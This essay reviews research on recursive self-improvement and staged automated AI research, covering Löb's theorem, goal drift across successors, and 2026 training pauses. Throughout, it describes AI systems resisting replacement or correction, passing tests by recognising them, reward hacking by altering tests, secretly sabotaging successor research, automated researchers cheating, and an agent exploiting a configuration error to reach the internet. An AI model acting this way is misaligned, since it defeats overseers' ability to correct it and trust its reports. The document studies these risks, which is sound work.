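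For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked 25 researchers at AI companies, universities and other organisations what might hold automated research back. Eleven mentioned computing power and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected AI to find having the ideas harder. Two thought AI could easily produce ideas but would struggle to tell the good ones from the bad. One doctoral student argued that a few research ideas matter far more than all the others, while models tend to learn what is typical.

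Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics were more likely to expect major obstacles. Only two of the 25 clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. Field and colleagues held the interviews in August and September 2025, before most of the rise in AI-written code and agent use described earlier. The participants were also not a random sample, since most of the 182 people invited did not take part. The numbers show which obstacles researchers thought of, but not how much each would slow progress.

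Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* makes the broader sceptical argument that AI is getting more reliable at many tasks, which is different from becoming superhuman in a few narrow ones. It predicted that AI would become far better than people at completing coding tasks and finding bugs, but that software as a whole would still face much the same constraints. The coding prediction has held up fairly well, but the one about constraints is harder to judge because people still choose the goals and check the results in most AI research.

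Tasks that resist automation might not stop an explosion if their number falls quickly enough. Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical study by Davidson and others, which found that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could overcome these bottlenecks. But Chan's team knows of no data on which tasks will be automated last, or how much those tasks will slow everything else.

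### Whether the loop is strong enough today

The condition *r* > 1 applies only once AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask whether AI already helps enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They multiply three numbers:

1. The percentage by which software efficiency improves for each 1 per cent increase in research effort. They use 1, because efficiency has roughly tripled each year while research inputs have also roughly tripled.
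2. The increase in research effort from a one-point increase in AI capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score.
3. The increase in capability from better software. They use 6.5, which means that a 1 per cent gain in efficiency raises the index by about 0.065 points.

Progress accelerates by itself if the product is above 1, so the product plays much the same role as Yudkowsky's *k*. Given the values for the first and third numbers, the second must be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, for progress to accelerate. This means each additional point of capability must make research about 15 per cent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, for example, so switching to it would have to increase the productivity of Anthropic's research by that much.

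Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the actual gain in productivity is 9 per cent per point. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers more productive at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff later reported that AI had made them four times as productive. Spread evenly over the 16 points, with compounding, that is about 9 per cent per point. A gain of 15 per cent per point would have made them more than nine times as productive.

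Cunningham and colleagues think the reported fourfold gain is very likely too high. If the true gain were twofold, productivity would rise by only about 4 per cent per point. The survey also concerned Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8, so the productivity gain and the 16 points do not describe exactly the same model. Engineers' productivity can also rise faster than total research effort, which depends on computation as well.

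However, an average over 16 points may hide a recent increase in the value of each point. Cunningham and colleagues expect each point to be worth more as AI improves, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each would have been worth about 19 per cent, which is above the threshold.

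The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate in which software efficiency improves tenfold each year instead of threefold. If research inputs still tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, and their rough estimate of 9 per cent would already exceed it. But research inputs may now be growing much faster too, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation used by coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

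These results are consistent with the estimates of *r* because AI now does only part of the research, so a better model increases total research effort by less than it would if AI did all of it. If research effort grew in proportion to software efficiency, the second and third numbers would multiply to 1, and the condition would again depend only on the returns to research. Cunningham and colleagues' value for those returns is exactly 1, which would put automated research on the border between steady and accelerating progress.

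Forecasters have been cautious about acceleration on this scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR study from August 2025 in which experts gave a median 20 per cent chance that growth in effective computing power, which counts both chips and better software, would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting events, gave it 8 per cent. Both forecasts came before the evidence of faster progress in 2026.

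### Limits on a system that rewrites itself

Most of this evidence comes from people who train new models and compare them. A system that understood and edited its own weights would avoid some of the same limits, but not all of them:

| Limit | Automated research | A system that edits its own weights |
|---|---|---|
| Improvements get harder to find | Applies | Applies, at an unknown rate |
| Experiments need computation | Applies, especially if experiments must grow with the largest models | Applies only to testing edits, which does not require training a new model |
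| Some methods need larger training runs | Applies until the company gets more chips | Applies more strictly if the network's size and design stay the same |
| Data runs short | Applies | Applies to new knowledge, but less to better use of what the system already knows |
| People have to do some of the work | Applies until research is fully automated | Applies until the system can judge its own edits |
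| Training takes months | Applies | Does not apply |

The greatest advantage of self-rewriting would be that experiments would take less compute. A model that edited its own memory could test the change by reading a few thousand documents, without training any new models. It could therefore try many more changes on the same chips, and Whitfill and Wu's more pessimistic result might not apply to it.

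An AI that rewrote its own software would still be limited by its existing network. A better architecture may not work with the old weights, and a model can't recover facts about the world that were never in its training data. To go beyond those limits, the AI would have to train a successor, which would require large experiments and long training runs.

Self-rewriting would also speed up only if the system's ability to find edits grew faster than the edits became harder to find. If each edit made the system 1 per cent better at finding edits but the next edit was 2 per cent harder to find, progress would slow down, however well the system understood itself. Yudkowsky's main evidence against such a slowdown was the evolution of the human brain, while the estimates of *r* are based on the work of human researchers. Neither shows how quickly a trained network would run out of useful edits.

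## Keeping goals intact through self-editing and through successors

An AI that becomes more capable may also end up with different goals. Lermen thinks the risk depends on how the AI improves. A system that understands itself well enough to rewrite itself probably knows how it encodes its preferences, so it may be able to leave them unchanged while it improves everything else. Automated researchers face the alignment problem again with every successor, because training shapes a model's goals along with its abilities. The goals of each generation could drift further from those of the first.

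Lermen claims only that self-rewriting may make goals easier to preserve. *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?*, the forum post that distinguished "easy" from "hard" self-improvement, claims that the hard kind carries no danger of misalignment because the AI modifies itself instead of creating a successor. But the post's definition already requires the AI's goals to stay the same, and a real edit might not meet that requirement.

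### Preserving a goal does not make it good

One commenter on the post gave the example of Agent-4 in *AI 2027*, which already has bad goals of its own when it turns itself into Agent-5. The rewrite works as intended, leaving people with a far more capable AI that has the same goals. An AI that was very good at preserving its goals might also resist its developers' attempts to correct them.

*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, similarly argues that an AI that can change itself will choose the changes it prefers, which may not be the ones people would like. Some people become kinder as they learn more about themselves, but a serial killer who becomes more intelligent and disciplined may not.

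An edit can also change goals by mistake. Suppose an AI keeps its goals in a readable list, and one of them is never to spend the company's money without permission. The AI then installs a faster method for categorizing its possible actions. The new method classifies renting a server as "running an experiment" instead of "spending money", so the AI starts renting servers without asking, even though its list of goals hasn't changed. To prevent this, the AI would have to know how the rest of its thinking affects what its goals mean in practice, which is much harder than knowing where the goals are stored.

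Language models don't have such a list, so a model that fine-tunes itself could change its goals without noticing. The advantage Lermen describes therefore applies only to a kind of AI that doesn't exist yet. An AI that could read its own goals in its weights could probably also read those of a successor with a similar design, so this ability would also help with staged research.

### Why an agent can't prove that its successor is reliable

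Even an AI that could read all of its own code would have trouble proving that its later versions will be reliable. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, which then do the same, like identical tiles repeating across a floor. Their model covers self-rewriting as well, because a rewritten agent is in effect a successor. They found an obstacle in the simplest version, where an agent acts only on proofs:

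1. Agent A has a goal and a proof system *T*, which is a set of axioms and rules of inference. A takes an action only if *T* proves that the action achieves the goal.
2. A considers building agent B, which follows the same rule with the same proof system but is faster or has better ideas. A can't work out everything B will do. If it could, it would have little reason to build B.
3. A can prove a general fact about B: if B takes an action, then *T* proves that the action achieves the goal.
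4. To approve B, A also has to show that whenever *T* proves that an action achieves the goal, the action really does achieve it.
5. A has only *T* to reason with, so *T* would have to vouch for its own proofs.

Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, rules this out in nearly every case. It states that *T* can prove "if *T* proves this statement, the statement is true" only when *T* can already prove the statement. A could therefore trust B's proof about a particular action only if A could have proved the same thing without B.

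The theorem follows from Gödel's earlier result that a consistent proof system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. Suppose *T* proves that if *T* proves some statement, the statement is true. Adding the axiom that the statement is false gives an enlarged system, which can prove that *T* does not prove the statement, because otherwise the statement would be true, contradicting the axiom. The new axiom causes a contradiction only if *T* proves the statement, so the enlarged system proves its own consistency. By Gödel's result, the enlarged system must then be inconsistent, which means that *T* proves the statement.

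A could avoid the problem by giving B a weaker proof system, one that A's own system can prove sound. B would then have to give its successor an even weaker system. If A starts with ten extra axioms, each stating that the system below it is sound, it can have a line of ten successors, but the last can't approve another. The agents might get faster and more knowledgeable, but their proof systems would get weaker with every rewrite.

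An agent can't avoid this problem by leaving its code unchanged either. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that a machine considering a change to its source code can't even affirm that its current reasoning is sound. The same difficulty affects the Gödel machine and any other design that relies entirely on proof.

### Partial answers to the problem of self-trust

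*Paradoxes of rational agency* suggests letting the second agent think but not act, so that the first has to accept only particular conclusions. For an AI that rewrites itself, this could mean putting parts of its code off limits. The protected parts would be safe from bad edits, but the AI could not improve them.

Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, proposes that each change a program makes to itself should come with a proof, so that people can establish properties of the program even as it changes. Establishing such properties is easier than proving that all the program's later reasoning will be sound. A programmer can state exactly what it means for a program never to delete a certain file, but nobody knows how to state, in a form a computer could check, that a neural network still has the goals its developers intended.

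Other researchers have looked for forms of reasoning that the theorem does not affect. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents use them to reason about themselves, and presents two that remain consistent. MIRI worked on what it called Vingean reflection (after Vernor Vinge), which means reasoning about an agent whose exact decisions you can't predict, usually because it is smarter than you. MIRI's *New report* (2015) describes this as one part of making sure that an intelligence explosion serves human interests. The Alignment Forum wiki's entry *Vingean reflection* gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers could not foresee its moves, but they knew how it searched through possible games, so they had good reason to believe that it was trying to win and was good at it.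 An AI would need similar grounds for trusting its successor.

Probabilistic reasoning offers a more promising solution. According to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for such reasoning. In 2016 MIRI researchers published a method called logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes more. It trusts its later estimates in a limited sense. Roughly, if it learned that it would later give a statement a probability of at least 90 per cent, it would give the statement about that probability now. The method needs far too much computation to be practical, and because it concerns beliefs, it does not show that an agent's goals would survive.

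Demski and colleagues sketch a proof that an agent that chooses its entire plan in advance never strictly prefers a plan that involves modifying itself, provided that its success depends only on what it does and not on how it thinks. They call this result unsatisfying because such an agent has no later decisions to trust. They also have a result for an agent that makes one decision at a time, but it requires the agent's separate decisions to fit together well, and they admit that the agent's trust then rests on a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its own decisions are good.

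A language model can edit itself or train a successor despite Löb's theorem, since neither requires a proof, just as people rely on software they have only tested. But the theorem weakens the hope that a transparent AI could guarantee that its goals would stay intact. Perfect knowledge of its code would give it better evidence about its later versions, though it would still have to take some of their reasoning on trust.

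### Aligning a chain of successors

The optimistic argument for staged research resembles a proof by induction. If the first model in a chain is aligned, and each model can align the next, then every model in the chain is aligned. People would have to align only the first model, which would not be much more capable than they are.

A participant in a forum discussion set out this argument for a world in which AI that can do all the research is close and resembles current models. Current models sometimes lie or flatter their users, but they mostly try to do what people ask, so the participant thought the first condition might be nearly met already. Researchers can work on the remaining flaws by experimenting with existing systems. After that, success would depend on how well each model aligns the next. The participant considered this scenario plausible but probably wrong.

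Others questioned the premise. One replied that newer models behave better partly because they notice when someone is testing them. A model with lasting memory and more freedom might also reach conclusions about its goals that never came up in short conversations.

Goals can also be lost later in the line of successors, because small changes may add up even if none is alarming. Suppose each model scores one point lower than its predecessor on an honesty test, and the company rejects only models that score more than two points below their predecessor. It would approve every model, and the twentieth successor would score 20 points below the first model. *SAHOO* (2026), a proposed set of safeguards for self-improving models, avoids this mistake by comparing each new model with the original instead of with the one before it.

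Lermen also expects successors to exploit weaknesses in training tasks that less capable models designed. For example, a model might write thousands of programming exercises with automatic tests and fail to notice that a program can pass by changing the tests. Its more capable successor finds the trick, and training rewards it for cheating. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it is especially likely in staged research because the model that designs the tasks is always weaker than the model that learns from them.

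A misaligned model may deliberately shape its successor. If it writes training data and evaluates intermediate versions, it has many chances to favour a version that shares its goals. It could do this through choices that each look reasonable, such as dropping a test as unreliable. Every later model would then start from the wrong goals, and those goals would last longer the better each model was at aligning its successor.

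An AI that revises its own methods of improvement can also weaken its safeguards. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a revised method may accept changes the old one would have rejected, so any guarantee about the old method needs to be checked again for the new one. The same applies to a system that edits itself. The mathematical results the survey cites on goal preservation concern idealised agents, and it treats long sequences of updates to language-model systems as an open question.

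### How small risks add up

Suppose each handover from one model to the next has a 99 per cent chance of keeping the goals intact, whatever happened at the others. The chance that they survive *n* handovers is then 0.99^*n*, which is 82 per cent for 20 handovers and 37 per cent for 100. Other levels of reliability give these results:

| Chance that goals survive one step | After 20 steps | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
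|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 0.003% | Practically zero |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 99% | 90% |

The calculation is the same for self-edits, but they can happen much more often than handovers. A company that trains a successor every three months needs five years for 20 handovers, whereas an AI that edits itself every hour makes 100 edits in just over four days. For the goals to have a 90 per cent chance of surviving a year, each of the company's four handovers could have a risk of failure of at most 2.6 per cent, and each of the AI's 8,760 edits a risk of at most about one in 83,000. A small edit is probably much safer than a training run, but it would have to be about 2,000 times safer to give the goals the same chance of surviving the year.

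In an older forum discussion, one participant considered a human mind running as software that made a billion changes to itself. The participant expected the mind either to end up with very different values or to stop making changes because it could not be confident enough in each one. Even if each change had only a one-in-a-billion risk of altering the mind's values, the chance of those values surviving all the changes would be only 37 per cent.

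In reality, the steps would not be independent, because an alignment method that works once will probably work again on a similar model. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a method always works and a 50 per cent chance that it works 98 per cent of the time. The first handover still has a 99 per cent chance of success, but the chance that all 100 handovers succeed is 57 per cent, rather than the 37 per cent it would be if the steps were independent. The risk could also be higher at later handovers, since a method that works on a slightly smarter successor may fail on one that can deceive its examiners.

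If tests catch nine out of ten failures and the company retrains the model each time, the risk per handover falls from 1 per cent to about 0.1 per cent, and the chance that the goals survive 100 handovers rises from 37 to 90 per cent. A company can run such tests whenever it finishes a new model, but an AI that edited itself every hour would have to do most of the checking itself, possibly with judgement that an earlier edit had already damaged.

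### Experiments on inherited traits

Models can pass on traits through data that seems unrelated to them. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, which they called subliminal learning. A "teacher" model instructed to love cats writes sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal. If a dangerous goal could spread this way, a company could inspect every line of a successor's training data and still miss it.

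Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect is fragile. They trained students on 10,000 examples of the teacher's output, filtered so that only numbers remained. LoRA leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. With an add-on of one size, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 9 per cent to 50 per cent, but the effect disappeared with a much smaller or larger one. It also mostly disappeared if the student's opening instructions differed from those used in training, and it disappeared completely when training adjusted all the weights.

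This is reassuring about one hidden way a model could pass a trait to its successor, because companies adjust all the weights when they train a new model from scratch. But the experiments used small models and mostly harmless preferences about animals. A model that writes training data can also pass on a trait openly, by including examples of it.

*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, an October 2026 study by Yijie Hao and Joyce Ho, tested what models do when they can influence their successors. Hao and Ho trained versions of five open models to describe "I" as one of five things: the weights, the running process, the model family, the goal or the preferences. The training examples contained no wishes or intentions. Hao and Ho then gave the models short scenarios with a choice of responses.

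Models trained to identify with their weights rejected a plan to replace those weights 45 percentage points more often than the original models. But when a maintainer proposed to shut them down and pass their work to an identical copy, they agreed 74 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent when the work would pass to an unrelated model. Models trained to identify with their goal agreed 95 per cent of the time for an identical copy and 52 per cent for an unrelated model. When the scenario gave the trained models control over a successor, they tended to build it as a continuation of themselves.

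The models chose from a list of options, so the study does not show that they would act this way in a real training run. But it suggests that a model's attitude to being changed depends on what it has learned to regard as itself. A model that identified with its exact weights might object to editing itself as much as to being replaced, while one that identified with its goal might accept either, as long as its goal stayed the same.

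### Whether an AI would refuse to improve itself

An AI that cares about its goals has a reason to avoid building a successor that might not share them. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2024) argues that most AIs able to improve themselves would therefore choose not to. He takes the usual reasons for people to fear a more capable AI and applies them to an AI that is deciding whether to make one.

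Salib imagines an AI rewarded for making paper clips. During training it learns to value bending metal into the shape of a paper clip, which is a slightly different goal. It trains a successor with the same reward, and the successor discovers that casting the clips in moulds is faster and comes to value casting. The developers get more paper clips, but the first AI has created a powerful competitor that doesn't care about bending metal. The result is the same if the AI retrains itself. Something similar has happened on a small scale in a game, where an AI rewarded for opening chests learned to collect keys and kept collecting them when it had far more keys than chests.

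Salib thinks that copying itself doesn't necessarily help an AI advance its goals. If an AI values only the metal that it bends itself, each copy will value only its own output and become a rival.

Whether an AI would stop depends on the order in which it gains three abilities:

| Order of abilities | What the AI does | Salib's initial view of the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Improving itself, recognising the risk, aligning improved versions | Improves for a while, then pauses until it can align the next version | Moderate |
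| Improving itself, aligning improved versions, recognising the risk | Improves without a pause | High |
| Recognising the risk before either of the others | Waits until it can do both | Low |
| Aligning improved versions before either of the others | Improves as soon as it can | High |

Salib expects AIs to gain the easiest abilities first. People of ordinary intelligence can understand the risk, but nobody has solved alignment, so he thinks AIs are much more likely to gain these abilities in one of the safer orders. He predicts that AI progress will level off around human level for a time, "at least if AIs have their way". He also thinks AIs could cooperate to avoid an arms race more easily than people can. The post on easy and hard self-improvement suggests that weaker AIs might help people slow the race to superintelligence, since a superintelligence would threaten both.

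Readers of a shorter version of the paper objected that an AI could run on faster chips, learn more about the world or build better tools with little risk to its goals, and that these changes might be enough to take it well beyond human level. Salib agreed that some improvements are safer, but he expected them to bring smaller gains. Another reader suggested that an AI could change itself a little at a time and keep backups. Salib answered that an AI whose goals had changed would want to keep the new ones, so it would not want to restore the backup.

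An AI could solve alignment for itself, so that its successors keep its goals, and still be unsafe for people. One reader thought an AI with a simple goal, such as making paper clips, could pass it on more easily than an AI with complicated human values. If so, caution would slow down the AIs that people would most like to see succeed. Some AIs may also not care whether their goals survive, and they would go ahead with improving themselves while the cautious ones waited.

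An AI might also take the risk because refusing is worse. If its developers are going to replace it anyway, it may prefer a successor that shares most of its goals to one that shares none. Developers can also tell an AI to do the work, and Claude and OpenAI's agents already do a large part of the research that leads to their successors. This does not refute Salib's prediction, which concerns more capable systems with settled goals of their own. But to avoid doing the work, such a system would have to either refuse openly or secretly do the research badly. If it refused openly, its developers could retrain it.

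## Whether the difference changes when alignment must be solved

If an AI could rewrite itself into a superintelligence within days, people would have to solve alignment before the rewriting began. Each improved version might exist for only a few hours, so nobody could study it, and it might work very differently from the systems safety researchers had tested. A rival project a few months behind would have no time to catch up, and what happened to everyone could depend on the goals of a single AI.

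Staged research would give people more chances to find mistakes. In his 2022 exchange with Soares, Christiano asked why aligning future AI systems should be so different from aligning existing ones. People would have to align both the AIs that do the research and the AIs that this research produces. He thought both might resemble larger, better-trained versions of current networks for a significant part of the process. A method for making today's models honest would probably need many corrections as models improved, but researchers could make each one after seeing what had gone wrong. Christiano accepted that AIs would eventually build something very unlike current systems.

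He also expected findings to spread between companies, as they do in ordinary AI research, which would make it harder for one project to pull far ahead. Companies now have reasons to keep their findings from spreading. Anthropic, for example, removed evidence from METR's report on its progress partly because the details might help others move faster.

A short lead would also matter more if progress accelerated. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that open models, whose weights anyone can download, are about four months behind the best closed ones. If everyone progressed ten times as fast, a developer still four months behind would be missing 40 months of progress at the old pace. Staged research could therefore also leave one project far ahead, though rivals and governments would have more warning.

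In a later forum discussion, one participant pointed out that AI will already matter a great deal by the time it can improve itself without people. The first such AI might face several capable rivals, which would make taking control harder, but it might also be connected to important computer systems from the start, which would make taking control easier.

### Sudden jumps without self-improvement

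Christiano thought it strange that Soares dismissed work on aligning current kinds of AI, unless Soares was confident that ordinary training would not drive the crucial improvements. Soares answered that he did expect something else to drive them, but that his view was "not particularly founded on RSI" (recursive self-improvement). He compared this to human evolution, where natural selection slowly brought our ancestors to a point at which another process took over and improved their performance much faster. That process was not self-improvement either, and he expected similar shocks in AI.

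Soares thinks self-improvement would make such a shock larger, but that it would be easier to start in a clean program than in a huge, opaque network. It might not matter until after the period of greatest danger. Soares and Bensinger add that a self-improving system would be even harder to understand and align. On this view, people would not be safe even if AI never rewrote itself.

Lermen also expects people to eventually lose control by default in both cases, even without a sudden jump, because each generation of AI would still be better at AI research than the last and progress would still be rapid. His post does not argue in detail that rapid progress leads to loss of control. That step requires alignment to fail somewhere along the chain of successors, and the two kinds of improvement differ in how much time they leave to prevent such a failure.

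Christiano asked why Soares expected sudden jumps. He wanted to know whether anything in existing machine learning looked like one, whether there was a general argument for them that did not depend on *k* passing 1, or whether Soares's view was based only on the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. He also asked why a gradual increase in the pace of research should lead to an extremely fast takeoff, since people could estimate its speed from past trends and growth models.

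Other participants gave several answers, one of which was that science often has moments when many things suddenly start to make sense. A new field starts from nothing, and one discovery can lead to many others. An AI that became able to found new fields might open several at nearly the same time.

Another participant pointed out that language models' average error falls smoothly as they grow, while particular skills can appear abruptly. A model that cannot usefully combine ideas from two research papers might be followed directly by one that produces five good ideas. In a third example, Go programs went from losing to professionals to being far better than any human in about two years, and none of them had redesigned itself.

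In reply to the argument about research papers, Christiano said that improvements to neural networks are usually modest and hard-won. He expected AI to develop them slightly faster than people before it developed them radically faster. Go is also a weaker example than it looks, because few organisations had tried hard to master it. In an industry where many companies compete for every improvement, somebody will usually find and sell the intermediate versions. But companies might all be competing to build the wrong kind of AI. If another kind has little commercial value until it is nearly complete, as in Byrnes's scenario, competition would not produce intermediate versions of it.

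The fairly smooth trends since 2022 favour Christiano on AI's general ability. They are less reassuring about alignment, because a small change in one skill can suddenly make a safety test useless. Suppose a misaligned model behaves badly in tests because it cannot tell them from real work. Its successor scores only one point higher on a general index but recognises nearly every test, so it behaves well until its developers deploy it, and its test results are no longer useful evidence about its goals.

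An AI may also reach a point where it can prevent people from correcting it. Until then, developers can learn from a failure and retrain the model, but afterwards a single failure might be permanent. Both self-rewriting and staged research could bring an AI to this point, so people have to solve alignment before then in either case. The two routes differ in how many similar but weaker systems people can study first.

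### A six-month study during an explosion

The extra time matters because AI could advance a long way during a single safety study. If automated research accelerates as much as Chan and colleagues estimate it might, a year of progress at today's pace would eventually take about five weeks. A six-month safety study would then span about five years of progress, and the model it examined would be as outdated at publication as a 2021 model is in 2026.

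The following table gives the amount of progress, measured at the old pace, that would take place during a study or a pause:

| Length of the study or pause | If progress is twice as fast | If progress is ten times as fast | If progress is fifty times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 4 weeks | 5 months | 2 years |
| Six weeks | 3 months | 14 months | 6 years |
| Three months | 6 months | 2.5 years | 12.5 years |
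| Six months | 1 year | 5 years | 25 years |

A study that began earlier would be much more useful. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, progress takes about 17 months to become ten times as fast, and it stays below three times its starting pace for the first year. A six-month study that began on the first day would finish after only about six and a half months' worth of progress at the starting pace. Most of the acceleration comes in the last five months, when six-month studies would be too slow.

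If an AI rewrote itself within a week, there would be no such year. Even with staged research, there would be such a year only if the acceleration started slowly. If full automation sharply raised the pace at once, the whole acceleration might take only about four months. People would still have the preceding years of partial automation, where Christiano's argument is strongest.

Things other than alignment also take time. Chan and colleagues point out that AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and administer them one by one. In computer security, AI could speed up attack and defence more equally.

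Safety research falls less far behind if AI speeds it up too. If AI did all of a six-month study ten times as fast, the study would take about 18 days and still span six months of progress. But AI may be unable to shorten some parts of a study. Suppose researchers need 60 days to observe a model working on long projects, and AI does the other 120 days' work ten times as fast. The study then takes 72 days, which is about two years of progress at the tenfold pace.

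### AI that does alignment research

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested how well AI can do this work. Their study, from Anthropic and the University of California, Berkeley, used Claude Opus 4.8 to build automated researchers that try to correct a particular fault in a smaller model. It covered ten faults, including deception, flattery, power seeking and giving in to requests designed to get around a model's safety training.

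For each fault, four agents first reviewed the existing research. Five automated researchers then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours:

1. An automated researcher read the review and the results so far, and chose a training method.
2. It described the method in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. A monitor compared the paper with the code and rejected methods that broke the rules, for example by copying answers from a stronger model.
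4. The automated researcher trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
5. A separate program tested the model and posted the score for all five to see.

A method's score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed. If training raised the share of the time a model was honest from 60 to 80 per cent, the method scored one half. Chen and colleagues combined three to five tests into one score, which was zero if the model failed to improve on even one of them. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

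The leading method for each fault also improved the model on a test the automated researchers had never seen. Selected methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times as large and reduced the faults in nearly all the simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. But large parts of the problem could remain, since the complete system closed 23 and 29 per cent of the gap in two comparisons on flattery.

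Chen and colleagues compared these methods with 30 ideas from 28 human safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each and covered seven of the faults. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the automated methods, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the automated result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Starting from a human idea did not improve the automated researchers' results. The automated researchers cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with the $150 an hour paid to the human researchers.

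A further experiment came closer to how one model might align its successor. Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had received some, but not most, of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best used only about 2,400 examples and raised the model's score to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the fully trained version that Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 was trying to improve the same kind of score that Chen and colleagues used to judge the result, so the seven-point gap may understate the released model's lead.

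These results make it harder to argue that only abilities will benefit from automation. But they apply to faults that people already know about and can test for, and Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. Chen and colleagues also warn that alignment may improve more slowly than ability, since serious faults may appear only when a model works for days at a time. With five automated researchers, 150 half-hour training runs take about 15 hours. If each attempt needed a three-day test, the same 150 attempts would take 90 days. At the tenfold pace, that is enough time for two and a half years of progress.

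A monitor that read the records afterwards found cheating by the automated researchers in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In most of these, the researchers resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score. In the others, they imitated the tests in their training data or tried to mislead the reviewer. None of the methods in the main results came from these 39 attempts. Chen and colleagues say that these models were not trying hard to avoid detection and that a model more intent on high scores might tamper with the tests themselves.

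### Errors that reviewers would miss

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a 2026 paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that automated safety research could mislead people even if no AI tried to sabotage it. They consider a series of models in which each helps people judge whether the next is safe. Someone eventually has to combine the evidence into a single estimate of the risk, and nobody can check that estimate by releasing a dangerous model to see what happens.

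Developers can usually measure the AI abilities they want to improve. Alignment researchers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty or studies of weaker models, and judge what it implies about a more capable system. People often get these judgments wrong, and training an AI to produce research that people approve of teaches it to repeat their mistakes. The errors that remain after training will tend to be the ones reviewers are worst at noticing.

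The evidence can also be misleading when every individual result is correct. Suppose three tests each fail to detect a dangerous model 10 per cent of the time. If their failures are independent, the chance that a dangerous model passes all three is one in a thousand. But if there is a 5 per cent chance that the model recognises all three as tests and behaves safely to pass them, the chance is at least one in twenty. Copies of one AI are likely to share assumptions and blind spots, so a thousand studies by automated researchers might provide much weaker evidence than as many by people who disagree with each other.

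Bowkis and colleagues accept that human research has the same problems. In most sciences, later experiments gradually correct the errors, but in alignment the first clear sign of a mistake might be a dangerous AI already in use. They conclude that developers must either find ways to divide difficult judgements into parts people can check, or predict how well a model's skill at research people can check will carry over to research they can't.

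This weakens Christiano's case but does not remove the advantage of working in stages. People can still compare an automated assessment of one model with how the model behaves later, and use any surprises to improve the next assessment. An AI that rewrote itself in a week would have to make all these judgements about its own new versions, with nobody else able to notice a mistake.

### The training pauses of 2026

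Staged research also gives people chances to stop, since a company can delay a training run or refuse to use the resulting model. AI companies did this several times in 2026. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that limited use of an internal model built for long tasks had revealed kinds of failure that the company's earlier tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access to the model and used the failures to design new tests, as is supposed to happen in Christiano's picture.

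A larger pause came after AI agents went beyond the limits of their tests. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company stopped some training while it improved its monitoring and isolated its research systems from the internet. OpenAI's *pacing our model development* adds that the pause did not cover all research, training or products. In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again after one of them used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October.

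On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed the initial training of its next generation of models. According to Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026), Anthropic wanted more time to improve alignment and security and may extend the delay.

| Company | What it stopped or postponed | How long | What continued |
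|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Other research and training, and products |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August | Smaller training runs and tests |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models | 11 days | Security tests, in which agents tried to escape |
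| Anthropic, November | Initial training of its next generation of models | At least six weeks, until January 2027 | Smaller-scale research, and products |

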